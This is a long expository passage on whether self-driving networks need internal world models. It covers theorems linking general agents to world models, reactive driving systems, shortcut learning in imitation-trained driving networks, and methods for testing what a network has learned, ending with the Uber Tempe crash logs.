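Each attempt against a van counts as two sub-goals, one for getting into position and edging forward and one for the van's response. The radio or heater adds one sub-goal to the total, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is √(0.42 / 18), or about 0.15. With a hundred attempts, the depth is 201 and the error is at most √(0.42 / 180), or about 0.05. Long goals can also make up for poor performance. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 201 still reveals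 the probability to within about 0.14.

For rare events, which are important in driving, the error bound can be large relative to the probability itself. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every thousand times a car passes one. At depth 201 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.0033, more than three times the probability, so an agent could meet the requirement while treating the event as impossible. Guaranteeing through this bound that the agent knows the probability to within a tenth of its value would take goals with about 220,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents that are not optimal, or that pursue goals of limited depth, may never have to learn some unlikely transitions.

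They also tried the method on a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average error was 0.171 for the least experienced agents on goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for the most experienced on goals of depth 600. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals and so broke the regret bound. However, these agents already contained an explicit world model, which they used to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing model, but it is not evidence that an agent without an explicit model would develop one.

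Real drivers cannot see everything, and many learned policies choose at random between actions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases. A randomising agent must have δ below one half, since an agent that tossed a coin before every bet would already achieve half the best possible success rate and reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. These are the largest errors for the street with the vans, again with δ = 0.1:

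| Attempts | Goal depth | Agent that never randomises | Agent that may randomise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Cifuentes's proof also needs much simpler goals. In the original proof, each bet on ten vans is a list of 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures. His version offers the agent only two sequences at a time, such as three vans in a row giving way or one van refusing. If P = 0.7, three in a row has a probability of 0.34 and one refusal 0.30, so the best policy chooses the three. With four vans instead of three, the probability falls to 0.24, so the best policy chooses the refusal. These two choices are enough to place P between 0.68 and 0.72.

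Cifuentes shows that the extension to hidden states covers even an environment in which every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, whether or not the agent can tell when it has reached one, and because there is no penalty for delay. After placing its bet, an agent can wander at random until it has made the required attempts. Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold if delay were penalised, and that it does fail in this environment if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. A car has limited time and must act on sensor data, so the theorem gives little reason to think that a driver must model what is behind a van.

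### How varied are a driver's goals?

All these proofs assume an agent that succeeds at many different goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues show that the steps matter in a second theorem about agents that look only one step ahead. Even if such an agent is optimal at every goal that its next action settles, nobody can recover any of the transition probabilities from its choices.

Suppose a lane-keeping system chooses, ten times a second, the steering angle most likely to keep the car in its lane for the next tenth of a second. It only has to know which angle is best. It makes the same choice whether the best angle works 99 per cent of the time and the next best 98 per cent, or the figures are 60 and 50. If every angle works equally well, any choice is optimal, and the choice carries no information about how well any of them works.

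A trip across a city may involve thirty turns in a particular order, but the navigation system can give them one at a time, so a driver who deals with each as it comes never has to weigh one long sequence against another. Passengers may name thousands of addresses, but between any two of them the car has the same tasks: keeping its lane, keeping its distance, turning, stopping and giving way. Nobody asks it to make exactly seven out of ten vans back down. The most important requirement in driving, never to hit anything, isn't among the theorem's goals, which concern only states to reach now, next or eventually. A car also can't get from every state to every other, because it can't recover from some collisions.

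Some driving decisions do have the right form. Suppose a driver is behind a lorry on a motorway and her exit is approaching. She can overtake the lorry before the exit or stay behind it until she leaves. If she drives at 30 metres per second, the lorry drives at 25, and she has to gain 60 metres on it to get past and back into her lane, overtaking takes 12 seconds and 360 metres of road. A policy that makes the right choice at every distance from the exit must switch from one option to the other at about 360 metres, and an experimenter could use the switching point to estimate how long overtaking takes.

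The policy might contain that information only as a threshold, such as "overtake if the exit is more than 400 metres away", without predicting anything. The theorem allows for this. Richens and colleagues say it proves that the policy encodes a world model but does not establish whether the agent uses that model to plan. An enormous table of rules that satisfied the regret bound would also encode a world model. Musk's argument requires an internal model that the policy uses to choose actions, and neither this theorem nor its extension proves that such a model exists, even in a fully general agent.

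The theorem is also awkward for Musk because it shows that a general agent has a world model, whereas he starts with a car that drives and hopes to reach generality. Applying the theorem to FSD would first require showing that FSD can achieve a wide range of goals, which is close to what he set out to prove. Richens and colleagues do argue that a good enough model could in principle support any well-defined task, but only in the environment it describes. A complete model of the street with the vans would help with any goal in that street, but not with goals in a kitchen.

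Driving varies more in its surroundings than in its goals, so an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt may fit it better. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. For example, a driver can usually rely on brake lights to tell when the car ahead is slowing down. If those lights are broken, she needs to know that the brakes, not the lights, slow the car. Richens and colleagues add that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same environment. The theorem gives some support to the first step of Musk's argument if "driving well" means driving well almost anywhere. It implies little about a car that works in a few mapped districts, where there may be too few shifts for the theorem to apply.

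None of this shows that a driving policy lacks a world model. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes that learning a policy need not involve explicit world modelling, but that good decisions often require a policy to capture the relevant dynamics implicitly. For driving, the mathematics does not support a much stronger claim than "often".

### Driving by reaction

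Very small networks have kept vehicles on the road. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a network with 29 units between its input and its output. It used a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse reading from a laser range finder to choose among 45 steering directions. The only information it carried from one image to the next was whether the road was lighter or darker than the ground beside it. After training on simulated road images, it steered a van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

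Nvidia's PilotNet did the same job on public roads in 2016. Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues trained it on less than a hundred hours of human driving to turn a single camera frame into a steering command. It had about 250,000 parameters; the figure Musk gave for the driving model in FSD version 15 is roughly 12,000 times larger. On a typical drive in New Jersey, PilotNet steered about 98 per cent of the time, by a measure that counted each human intervention as six seconds of human driving and excluded lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also drove ten miles of a highway without intervention. Because it processed one frame at a time, PilotNet could not detect motion, let alone predict where anything would go.

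ALVINN and PilotNet show that following a road does not require a world model. People chose the route for both systems, and neither had to deal with a pedestrian. Small steering errors are also easy to correct. If the car drifts 20 centimetres to the left, the next image shows the drift, and the network can correct it long before the car reaches the edge of the road.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built a general theory on this kind of feedback. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that a robot does not need an internal description of its surroundings, because it can look at the surroundings themselves. In his phrase, the world is its own best model. His robots had layers of simple behaviours. One layer steered away from obstacles, another wandered about, and a third headed for distant places. Each connected sensors to motors fairly directly, and none consulted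 a central map. Richens and colleagues offer their theorem partly as a reply to Brooks, who thought that reactions could account for all intelligent behaviour. The two positions may be compatible on driving, since Brooks could be right about most of what a car does even if he is wrong about general agents.

Human drivers seem to use a similar economy when they brake. In 1976 the psychologist David Lee showed that a driver can get the time left before a collision directly from the image in her eye. Suppose the car ahead is 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres away, and she is closing on it at 10 metres per second. Its image has an angular size of about 1.8 / 20 = 0.09 radians. The image is growing at 1.8 × 10 / 20² = 0.045 radians per second. Dividing the size by the rate of growth gives

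0.09 / 0.045 = 2 seconds,

which is the time to contact. She needs to know neither the distance nor the speed. A car twice as wide would have an image twice as large growing twice as fast, so its width cancels out too.

She can use the same quantity to judge whether she is braking hard enough. If she is braking just hard enough to stop at the other car's bumper, the time to contact falls by half a second every second. If it falls faster than that, she must press harder. In the example she needs to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, but she can find the right pressure by watching the image and adjusting her foot, without calculating anything.

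One could call time to contact a small prediction, since it gives the moment of impact. But it is much less than a world model, because it assumes a constant closing speed and does not compare possible actions. It can also overestimate the time left. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart, when the one in front brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Half a second later the gap is 19.25 metres and the closing speed is 3 metres per second, which gives a time to contact of 6.4 seconds. If the front car keeps braking and the rear car keeps its speed, they will actually collide in 2.1 seconds. A driver who foresees that the front car will keep slowing can tell that she has only about a third of the calculated time. But she could also avoid the collision by simply reacting to the brake lights.

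Animals have also learned to steer vehicles. In 2019 a group led by Kelly Lambert at the University of Richmond reported that rats could drive a small car made from a plastic container, gripping copper bars to move it towards a piece of sweet cereal. Rats from cages full of objects to explore learned to drive better than rats from plain laboratory cages. In 2022 Shachar Givon and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University tested whether a fish's ability to navigate still works on land by putting goldfish in a wheeled tank that rolled in whatever direction the fish faced when it swam up to the glass. Six goldfish learned to reach a pink target for food, starting from different places and passing decoys of other colours.

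The rat and goldfish experiments show that an animal can control a vehicle without human-level intelligence. They don't show how little a driver needs, because the animals already had a working sense of space. Neither experiment involved traffic or tested whether the animals predicted anything, and a goldfish could succeed by heading for whatever is pink.

### When a reaction comes too late

When keeping a lane, following a car or approaching a pink target, a driver can see the error while there is still time to correct it. Conant and Ashby distinguished correcting an error from preventing it, using the example of a cow that can respond to cold after its blood temperature has dropped or respond to cold air on its skin before it drops. They regarded waiting for the error as the inferior method because some error must occur first. On the road, that method fails if the first visible sign comes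 too late to act on.

A car may need to slow down for a child hidden behind a parked van. At 10 metres per second, the car in the earlier example needed 13.3 metres to stop. If a child may step out only 8 metres ahead, the car must already have slowed to about 7.2 metres per second before there is any child to react to. A forecast that somebody might be there would justify slowing down, but so would the rule "slow down beside parked vans", which responds to something the car can see.

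The rule works, but it also slows the car beside a van parked against a blank wall, where nobody could step out. An engineer can add an exception for walls, and then another for a wall with a gate in it. School hours, an ice-cream van and a ball in the gutter all change the risk too, and each may need its own rule. A driver who represents the hidden space and what could be in it can handle all these cases with that one piece of knowledge. A rule could handle any one of them without prediction, but prediction becomes the simpler solution as the cases multiply, and the only practical one if they include cases that nobody thought to write down or put in the training data.

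Merging onto a motorway requires a driver to take account of her own future movement. Suppose she is on the slip road at 20 metres per second, the traffic is moving at 30, and she accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. She matches the traffic's speed after 5 seconds, having covered 125 metres while the traffic covers 150. The gap she joins is therefore one that is 25 metres behind her when she starts to accelerate, because the gap beside her will have moved ahead. She could do this without the calculation by adjusting her speed so that a chosen gap stays at the same angle over her shoulder, since two things that approach each other at a constant angle will meet. But she can't tell from the angle alone whether they will meet before the slip road ends. If it ends after 110 metres, she needs to know before she accelerates that she can't reach this gap in time.

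Negotiation is harder still, because each driver's behaviour depends on the other's. If two cars meet at a narrow gap and both follow the rule "wait until the other one moves", neither will move. One driver can break the deadlock by edging forward and watching what happens, which is Brooks's method of using the world as its own model. This works because a driver who misjudges the other at walking pace can still stop.

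A driver turning across a main road in front of a lorry doing 25 metres per second can't pull out to see whether the lorry will slow down and then take the move back. Before she moves, she has to compare what is likely to happen if she goes with what is likely to happen if she waits, and that requires a prediction that depends on her own action. She can avoid the problem by waiting for a gap long enough that the lorry's response doesn't matter, as a cautious robotaxi might, but in heavy traffic such a gap may not come for many minutes.

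The first step of Musk's argument is therefore most plausible for a car that has to get through dense, unfamiliar traffic without excessive waiting. Even that car may need only a small model of the world. To judge the lorry, a driver has to predict the movement of a few vehicles over five or ten seconds and guess how their drivers will respond to her movements. A model that can do this meets the definition of a world model, but it doesn't need to include what the lorry is carrying or why anyone wants it delivered.

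## How can one tell whether a driving network has learned the world or a shortcut?

Engineers who train a network to imitate human drivers score it only on how closely its output matches what the human did. A network that forecasts what an approaching lorry will do scores no better than one that relies on a shortcut, as long as both produce the human's path. The shortcut will usually also work when the engineers test both networks on more recordings of the same kind.

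### High scores without cameras

For several years researchers compared end-to-end driving networks on nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 short drives recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. In these open-loop tests, a network received the sensor data from one moment and proposed a path for the next three seconds. Its main score was the distance between that path and the one the human driver had taken.

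Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tested a driving network without cameras or lidar. Its only input was 21 numbers: twelve for the car's position and heading at four recent moments, three for its velocity, three for its acceleration, and three for a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. The paths it planned were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's. The average error was 0.37 metres for VAD, the best camera-based network in the comparison, and 1.03 metres for UniAD, another well-known one. The network without cameras had a slightly higher collision rate than VAD, but the difference was two or three cases out of 4,819.

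The command revealed a little of the answer, because Zhai and colleagues followed common practice and set it to "left" or "right" if the car moved more than 2 metres to that side within the next three seconds. Without the command, the error was still only 0.35 metres. The researchers called their network "an impractical toy incapable of functioning in real-world scenarios".

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected to using past positions in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, because a human driver had produced them. Their own version without cameras kept only the car's current motion and the command. They also scored every method the same way and added a measure of how often a proposed path crosses the edge of the road. The results below are averages for paths of one, two and three seconds.

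| Method | Distance from human's path | Paths that hit a road user | Paths that cross the road's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| Own motion and command only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
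| VAD with own motion and blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |

A rule that continues straight at the current speed had a smaller distance error than both camera-only networks. After three seconds it was off by 1.33 metres, about the error it would make if the human driver were accelerating gently at 0.3 metres per second squared. Cars drive straight in 73.9 per cent of the data, so the rule is nearly right most of the time.

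The most troubling result is in the last row, where Li and colleagues gave blank images to a version of VAD that had learned from both cameras and the car's motion. It could no longer detect a single vehicle or pedestrian, but its average error grew by only 9 centimetres. It still did better on all three scores than the VAD that had working cameras but no information about its speed. When they left the images intact and halved the speed given to the network, the error rose to 3.19 metres. Some change is reasonable, since a slower car covers less ground, but the images still showed the street going by at the true speed, and the network did not use them to correct the speed it was given.

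The cameras did help VAD, whose paths crossed the edge of the road 50 per cent more often without them. Li and colleagues also found that training a simple camera-based network to recognise the road layout cut its collision rate on turns from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent. Turns made up only 13 per cent of the test, so the gain was hard to see in the overall averages.

Newer benchmarks make the shortcut less useful. In 2024 Daniel Dauner and colleagues released NAVSIM, which leaves out most scenes where carrying straight on would be good enough and follows each proposed path for four seconds in a simple simulation. A network given only data on the car's own motion scored about 66 out of 100, while one with cameras and lidar scored 84 and human drivers scored 95. However, the network proposes its path only once, so NAVSIM doesn't test how it responds to the results. In the same year Xiaosong Jia and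 colleagues released Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes in a simulator. The camera-free design of Zhai and colleagues failed on every route. UniAD and VAD succeeded on only about 16 and 15 per cent, so their good scores on nuScenes had also been weak evidence that they could drive well.

Developers now report both kinds of result. *PHYSWAM* (2026), which describes a driving model from researchers in California and at Toyota, gives scores on NAVSIM and tests the model in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, without training it on HUGSIM's scenes. Closed-loop results also depend on the simulator, whose mistakes are hard to separate from the policy's, as in WorldLens. Even passing a fair test would not settle whether the model has learned the world or a shortcut, because a policy made of many good reactions could also complete the routes.

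### Braking because the brake light is on

A network that relies on its own speed treats a result of driving as a reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this error with two imaginary networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first gets images of the road and the dashboard, and the second gets the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the first network learns to brake when the light is on.

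Suppose the recordings include a ten-minute drive at ten frames a second, in which the driver brakes 20 times for three seconds each. The rule "brake if the brake light is on" is wrong only on the frames where the driver starts to brake or lets go. That makes 40 errors in 6,000 frames, so the rule is right 99.3 per cent of the time. A network that responds to pedestrians might start and finish each stop half a second early or late. It would make 200 errors and be right 96.7 per cent of the time, but only this network can drive the car. A network that follows the brake-light rule would never stop, because the light comes on only when the brake is pressed and nobody else is there to press it.

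More input makes the driving worse in this example because it gives the network an easier way to predict the human's actions. While the human drives, the light tends to be on when a pedestrian is present. Once the network drives, its own actions determine whether the light is on, so the network itself causes a distribution shift in which that correlation no longer holds.

The brake light is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in experiments. In one, they trained networks to play the video game Pong from recorded games and added a number in the corner of the screen that showed the player's previous move. With the number visible, the networks predicted the recorded moves more accurately but played worse. For driving, they point to results by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The network that received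 the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than the one that didn't. When driving in the game, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the most common form of this fault the copycat problem. The network learns to repeat the previous action. Human drivers rarely change their actions from one tenth of a second to the next, so a network that copies can predict them accurately and still drive badly. In 2019 Felipe Codevilla and colleagues described simulated cars that stopped at a junction and never moved again. In the training data, a stationary car usually stayed still in the next frame too.

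An intervention exposes the confusion. In the recordings, the probability that the human is braking, given that the light is on, is close to 1. If an experimenter switches the light on by hand, the human ignores it:

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake | do(light off)).

The word "do" means that somebody sets the light instead of just observing it. A network that has learned the right cause should satisfy this equation, and one that brakes in response to the light will not. If the light and the braking always go together in passive recordings, no number of those recordings can replace switching the light.

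De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then searched for subsets that led to good play. For Pong, they first compressed the screen into 30 variables, which gives about a billion subsets. Instead of trying them all, they estimated how much each variable helped from a limited number of trial games. The selected variables covered the ball and the paddles, and left out the number in the corner. They tested the method on simple control tasks and video games, where a bad choice of inputs only loses a game. Doing the same with a real car would be too dangerous, because some of the subsets would leave out pedestrians. A more recent proposal, *GABRIL* (2025), uses data on where humans look to steer a network's attention towards the causes of their actions.

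Developers could also remove the shortcut by removing the history from the input, as Nvidia in effect did with PilotNet. But the network would then have no evidence of things that have gone out of sight.

### Good directions from a bad map

Copying the last action is a crude shortcut. A network can also produce long, correct and apparently well-planned sequences of actions without a consistent picture of where it is. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports this in networks trained to give directions in Manhattan.

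The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides and computed routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "north, north, east". The networks were given neither the map nor any pictures of streets. One was trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, and another on 91 million random routes that wander about the city.

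Given new pairs of places, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether it had learned a map of the streets. A taxi can reach the same corner by going north and then east, or east and then north, and the same streets lie ahead of it either way. They therefore checked whether the network allowed the same onward directions after two different routes to the same place, and different onward directions from different places. A perfect map scores 1 on both checks.

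| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next direction is legal | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Current intersection can be read from the network | 91% | 99% |
| Same place, same onward directions | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Different places, different onward directions | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid trips, no forced turns | 99% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 1% chance of a forced turn at each step | 69% | 99% |
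| Valid trips, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid trips, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each network's directions. Their method used real streets wherever possible and added an imaginary one only when the directions required it. For the network trained on random routes, the map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers that passed over whole blocks. To check whether random errors could explain the odd streets, they took directions from the true map and added errors at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those directions looked far more like Manhattan than the network's map did.

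In the last four rows of the table, the experimenters sometimes replaced the network's chosen direction with another legal one. They left every street open and made sure that a valid route to the destination always remained. When each step had a 1 per cent chance of a forced turn, the success rate of the network trained on shortest routes fell by 30 percentage points. The training examples average about 40 entries each, so if the test trips were similar, only about a third of them included a forced turn. One forced turn was apparently enough to make most of those trips fail.

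A model can get almost every next step right and still have such a poor map, because most steps are easy. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full. Following a road is similar, since the same small steering corrections work almost everywhere on it.

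The network trained on random routes also had an incoherent map, but it handled forced turns until they became very frequent. Its training data included routes to destinations from places where no sensible driver would have gone. Recordings of good human driving are more like the shortest routes, because they contain few examples of a car recovering from a wrong position. When Nvidia trained PilotNet, it dealt with this by adding images that looked as if the car had drifted out of position.

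Later work suggests that the networks' design also contributed to the original result. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports substantially better results on the taxi data from networks with about the same number of parameters but 48 layers instead of 12. The researchers also tested only trips that needed no longer planning than the training examples, so that a failure to plan would not be mistaken for a bad map. Both changes make it harder to treat the original result as a limit on what such networks can learn. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still uses the benchmark because the benchmark reveals broken connections that next-step tests miss.

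### Predicting orbits without gravity

The taxi tests examine a network on the task it learned. In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied the assumptions that guide how a network learns a new one. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse to its orbit. Isaac Newton explained the ellipse with a law of force that also applied to problems that had nothing to do with planets. If a network that predicts orbits has learned something like Newton's law, it should quickly learn other tasks based on that law.

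Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. They then trained it further to report the gravitational force on each planet, which is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Given 1 per cent of the correct forces in our own solar system as examples, it predicted the others poorly. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for the formula that best described the network's answers. For each of five samples it found a different one. One of these, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not involve the distance at all. A simpler model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the software to Newton's law every time.

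The strange formulas are weak evidence that the network had five laws of its own, because the software may only have been fitting noise. But the network also predicted forces poorly despite predicting orbits extremely well, and that finding doesn't depend on the formulas.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network began training with no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added small errors to the past positions during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes. They then varied how many past positions the network received. When it received the last 100, its internal activity encoded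 the shape of the ellipse almost exactly and the force only roughly, while with only the last two, the reverse was true.

The network with the longer memory also made better predictions, so an engineer who picked the network with the lowest error would have picked the Keplerian network over the Newtonian one. In *Grand Theft Auto V*, too, a network given more history predicted better but drove worse. The Keplerian network is still useful for predicting what will happen next wherever planets follow ellipses, but it lacks a law that would still hold in a different situation. For a car, the corresponding worry is a network that forecasts ordinary traffic well but goes wrong when something such as ice makes vehicles move in an unusual way.

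### Reading variables out of a network

Researchers have four main ways to test what a network has learned beyond checking its scores. From weakest to strongest, they read variables out of the network, alter those variables and watch its behaviour, change the scene so that the shortcut and the real cause would lead to different actions, or teach the network a new task from a few examples.

To read a variable, they usually train a probe, a very simple model that takes the numbers in one of the network's layers and tries to recover some fact about the scene. A linear probe computes

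x̂ = w·h + b,

where h is the list of numbers in the layer, x̂ is the estimate of, say, a pedestrian's speed, and the researchers fit w and b on examples. If the probe does well on new scenes, and much better than the same probe on an untrained network, then the trained network holds that information. In the taxi study, probes found the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time in trained networks and 10 per cent of the time in an untrained one.

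Those same networks had incoherent maps, so a probe can succeed even when the network has a poor world model. The information may be present without affecting the output. In the driving network VAD, no probe is needed, because the network outputs the vehicles and pedestrians it detects. With working cameras, it detected many of them. Blanking the images removed all these detections but barely changed the planned path. Tesla's network also produces readable outputs, but their existence doesn't show that the steering depends on them.

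Probes can also miss variables the network has learned. A linear probe fails if the network stores a variable nonlinearly. Researchers must also know in advance which variable to look for, as Liu and colleagues point out, and nobody has a complete list of what a good driver keeps track of.

### Altering what the network holds

A researcher who has found a variable in a network can change it to test whether it affects the network's behaviour, which a probe alone can't show. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. They located the network's record of the board and changed the colour of one disc in it, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

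The test could show whether the network is forecasting or only reacting in the street with the parked van, where the child will reach the car's path in 1.3 seconds. A researcher changes only the network's record of her speed, from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second, so that she would need 4 seconds to reach the car's path. If the car brakes less, the network takes her speed into account. If it brakes exactly as before, the network may be reacting only to the presence of a child, though a network that forecasts very cautiously would brake the same way.

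Passing would still not prove that the network compares possible actions. It might have learned a rule for braking based directly on the child's speed. To find an internal model, the researcher would have to locate a prediction that depends on the car's own action, such as where the child will be if the car keeps going, and then show that altering this prediction changes the choice. But the alteration can push the network into a state that no real scene would produce, and its behaviour in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally drives.

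*PHYSWAM* describes a network on which researchers could try this more directly. The network generates future video, distances and the car's path together, and these outputs can influence one another at every step. When its developers trained it to keep the predicted distances and motion consistent with lidar measurements, its driving scores and distance predictions improved. That suggests the forecast and the path share useful information. But the network chooses a path by generating several and taking the one closest to the rest, without comparing the futures it predicts. A researcher could replace a predicted lorry with an empty road partway through generation and see whether the car's path changes.

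### Making the shortcut and the cause disagree

Changing the scene tests the whole system, from sensors to steering, and doesn't require anyone to find a variable first. The experimenter guesses what the shortcut might be and builds a case where it gives the wrong answer. For example, she covers the dashboard light, or switches off the brake lights of the car ahead while it slows down. Forcing a taxi down a side street works similarly, because it takes the network off the routes where familiar sequences are enough.

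Bernhard Jaeger and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in 2023, in leading networks that drove in a simulator. When one of these cars drifted out of its lane, it returned mostly by steering towards the next point on its navigation route, which lay in the middle of the lane, although it seemed to be recognising the lane itself. When the points were spaced further apart, the cars recovered much less well.

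Vision-language models need the same scrutiny. In 2025 Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues asked 12 of them questions about driving scenes, sometimes with damaged images and sometimes with no image. Many models still gave plausible answers without an image, apparently from general knowledge about traffic and hints in the questions. The models were answering questions, not driving, but the result is a reason for caution about systems that explain their actions in words, because an explanation such as "I am slowing for the pedestrian at the crossing" is a safe guess at many crossings.

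Passing such a test rules out only the shortcuts that the experimenter thought of. A car that slows for a lead vehicle with dead brake lights is not relying on the lights, but it may be relying on the vehicle's shadow. More varied changes rule out more shortcuts, and Richens and Everitt derive a causal model from the ability to adapt to such changes. Failures are also hard to interpret. A network may drive badly when shown a blank image or a street with faulty generated graphics because it met nothing like them in training. This objection does not apply to VAD's result, because VAD hardly changed its path at all.

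### Teaching a new task from a few examples

When a network is given only a few examples of a task, its answers to new cases depend on how it already tends to generalize. Vafa and colleagues wanted to measure that tendency. Their method gives a network many small, invented tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world. In Othello, they randomly assigned an answer of 0 or 1 to every board position. A network that represents games by their board positions should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards.

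The networks did badly, although about 90 per cent or more of their preferred moves were legal. On the first measure, one standard type of network scored 0.70 after training on millions of games and 0.71 without that training. On the second, training lowered its score from 0.84 to 0.62. When Vafa and colleagues had another type of network reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. It had kept enough information about the board to choose its next move, and it treated boards with the same legal moves as alike.

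A driving network could learn a shortcut. Suppose human drivers slow to the same speed for a van that might hide a child and for a speed bump. A network trained to imitate them need not distinguish the two until someone gives it a task in which they differ. Researchers could use fifty short clips to teach the trained network to predict how long a pedestrian will stay in the lane. They would compare it with an untrained network of the same size and with a simple model that receives the true positions and speeds. If the driving network learned much faster than the untrained one and came close to the simple model, that would be strong evidence that it had organised its knowledge around pedestrians and how they move.

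Even this test can mislead. If the network is given too many examples, it learns the answer during the test. It may also fail to use knowledge it has because the format is badly chosen, and Liu and colleagues have shown how much the format mattered for the planets. Researchers must decide beforehand what counts as the true state, so a network that tracks the scene in a different but equally good way might look worse than it is.

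Three of the four tests require access to the network's parameters. Nvidia has released the parameters of its driving model Alpamayo, so outsiders can try all four tests on it. Tesla and Waymo have not released theirs, so outsiders can test their networks only by changing the scene, and most of those changes are safe to make only on a closed track.

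## What do failures and safe miles on real roads show?

A driving system on public roads sometimes faces situations that outsiders have no way to test it on, such as traffic lights going dark or a person landing in front of the car. If the result is bad enough, investigators obtain the logs and publish what the software registered from moment to moment.

Those details often show what kind of error occurred. A driver who doesn't notice a child at the kerb has made a perception error. If he notices her but expects her to stay where she is, he has made a prediction error. If he sees a ball roll into the road and judges its path correctly, but doesn't think of a child running after it, he doesn't understand why balls roll into roads.

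### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The software was driving at about 44 miles per hour, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go.

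| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
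| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her throughout, but the software discarded the record of her past positions each time it changed her classification. Without that record, it couldn't determine which way she was moving. It treated her as stationary or assigned her the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle, continuing along its lane. The design gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted her crossing from her observed speed if it had classified her as a pedestrian for long enough, but it never classified her as one.

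The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Uber had limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, but even within those limits the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for a second, a precaution Uber had added against false alarms.

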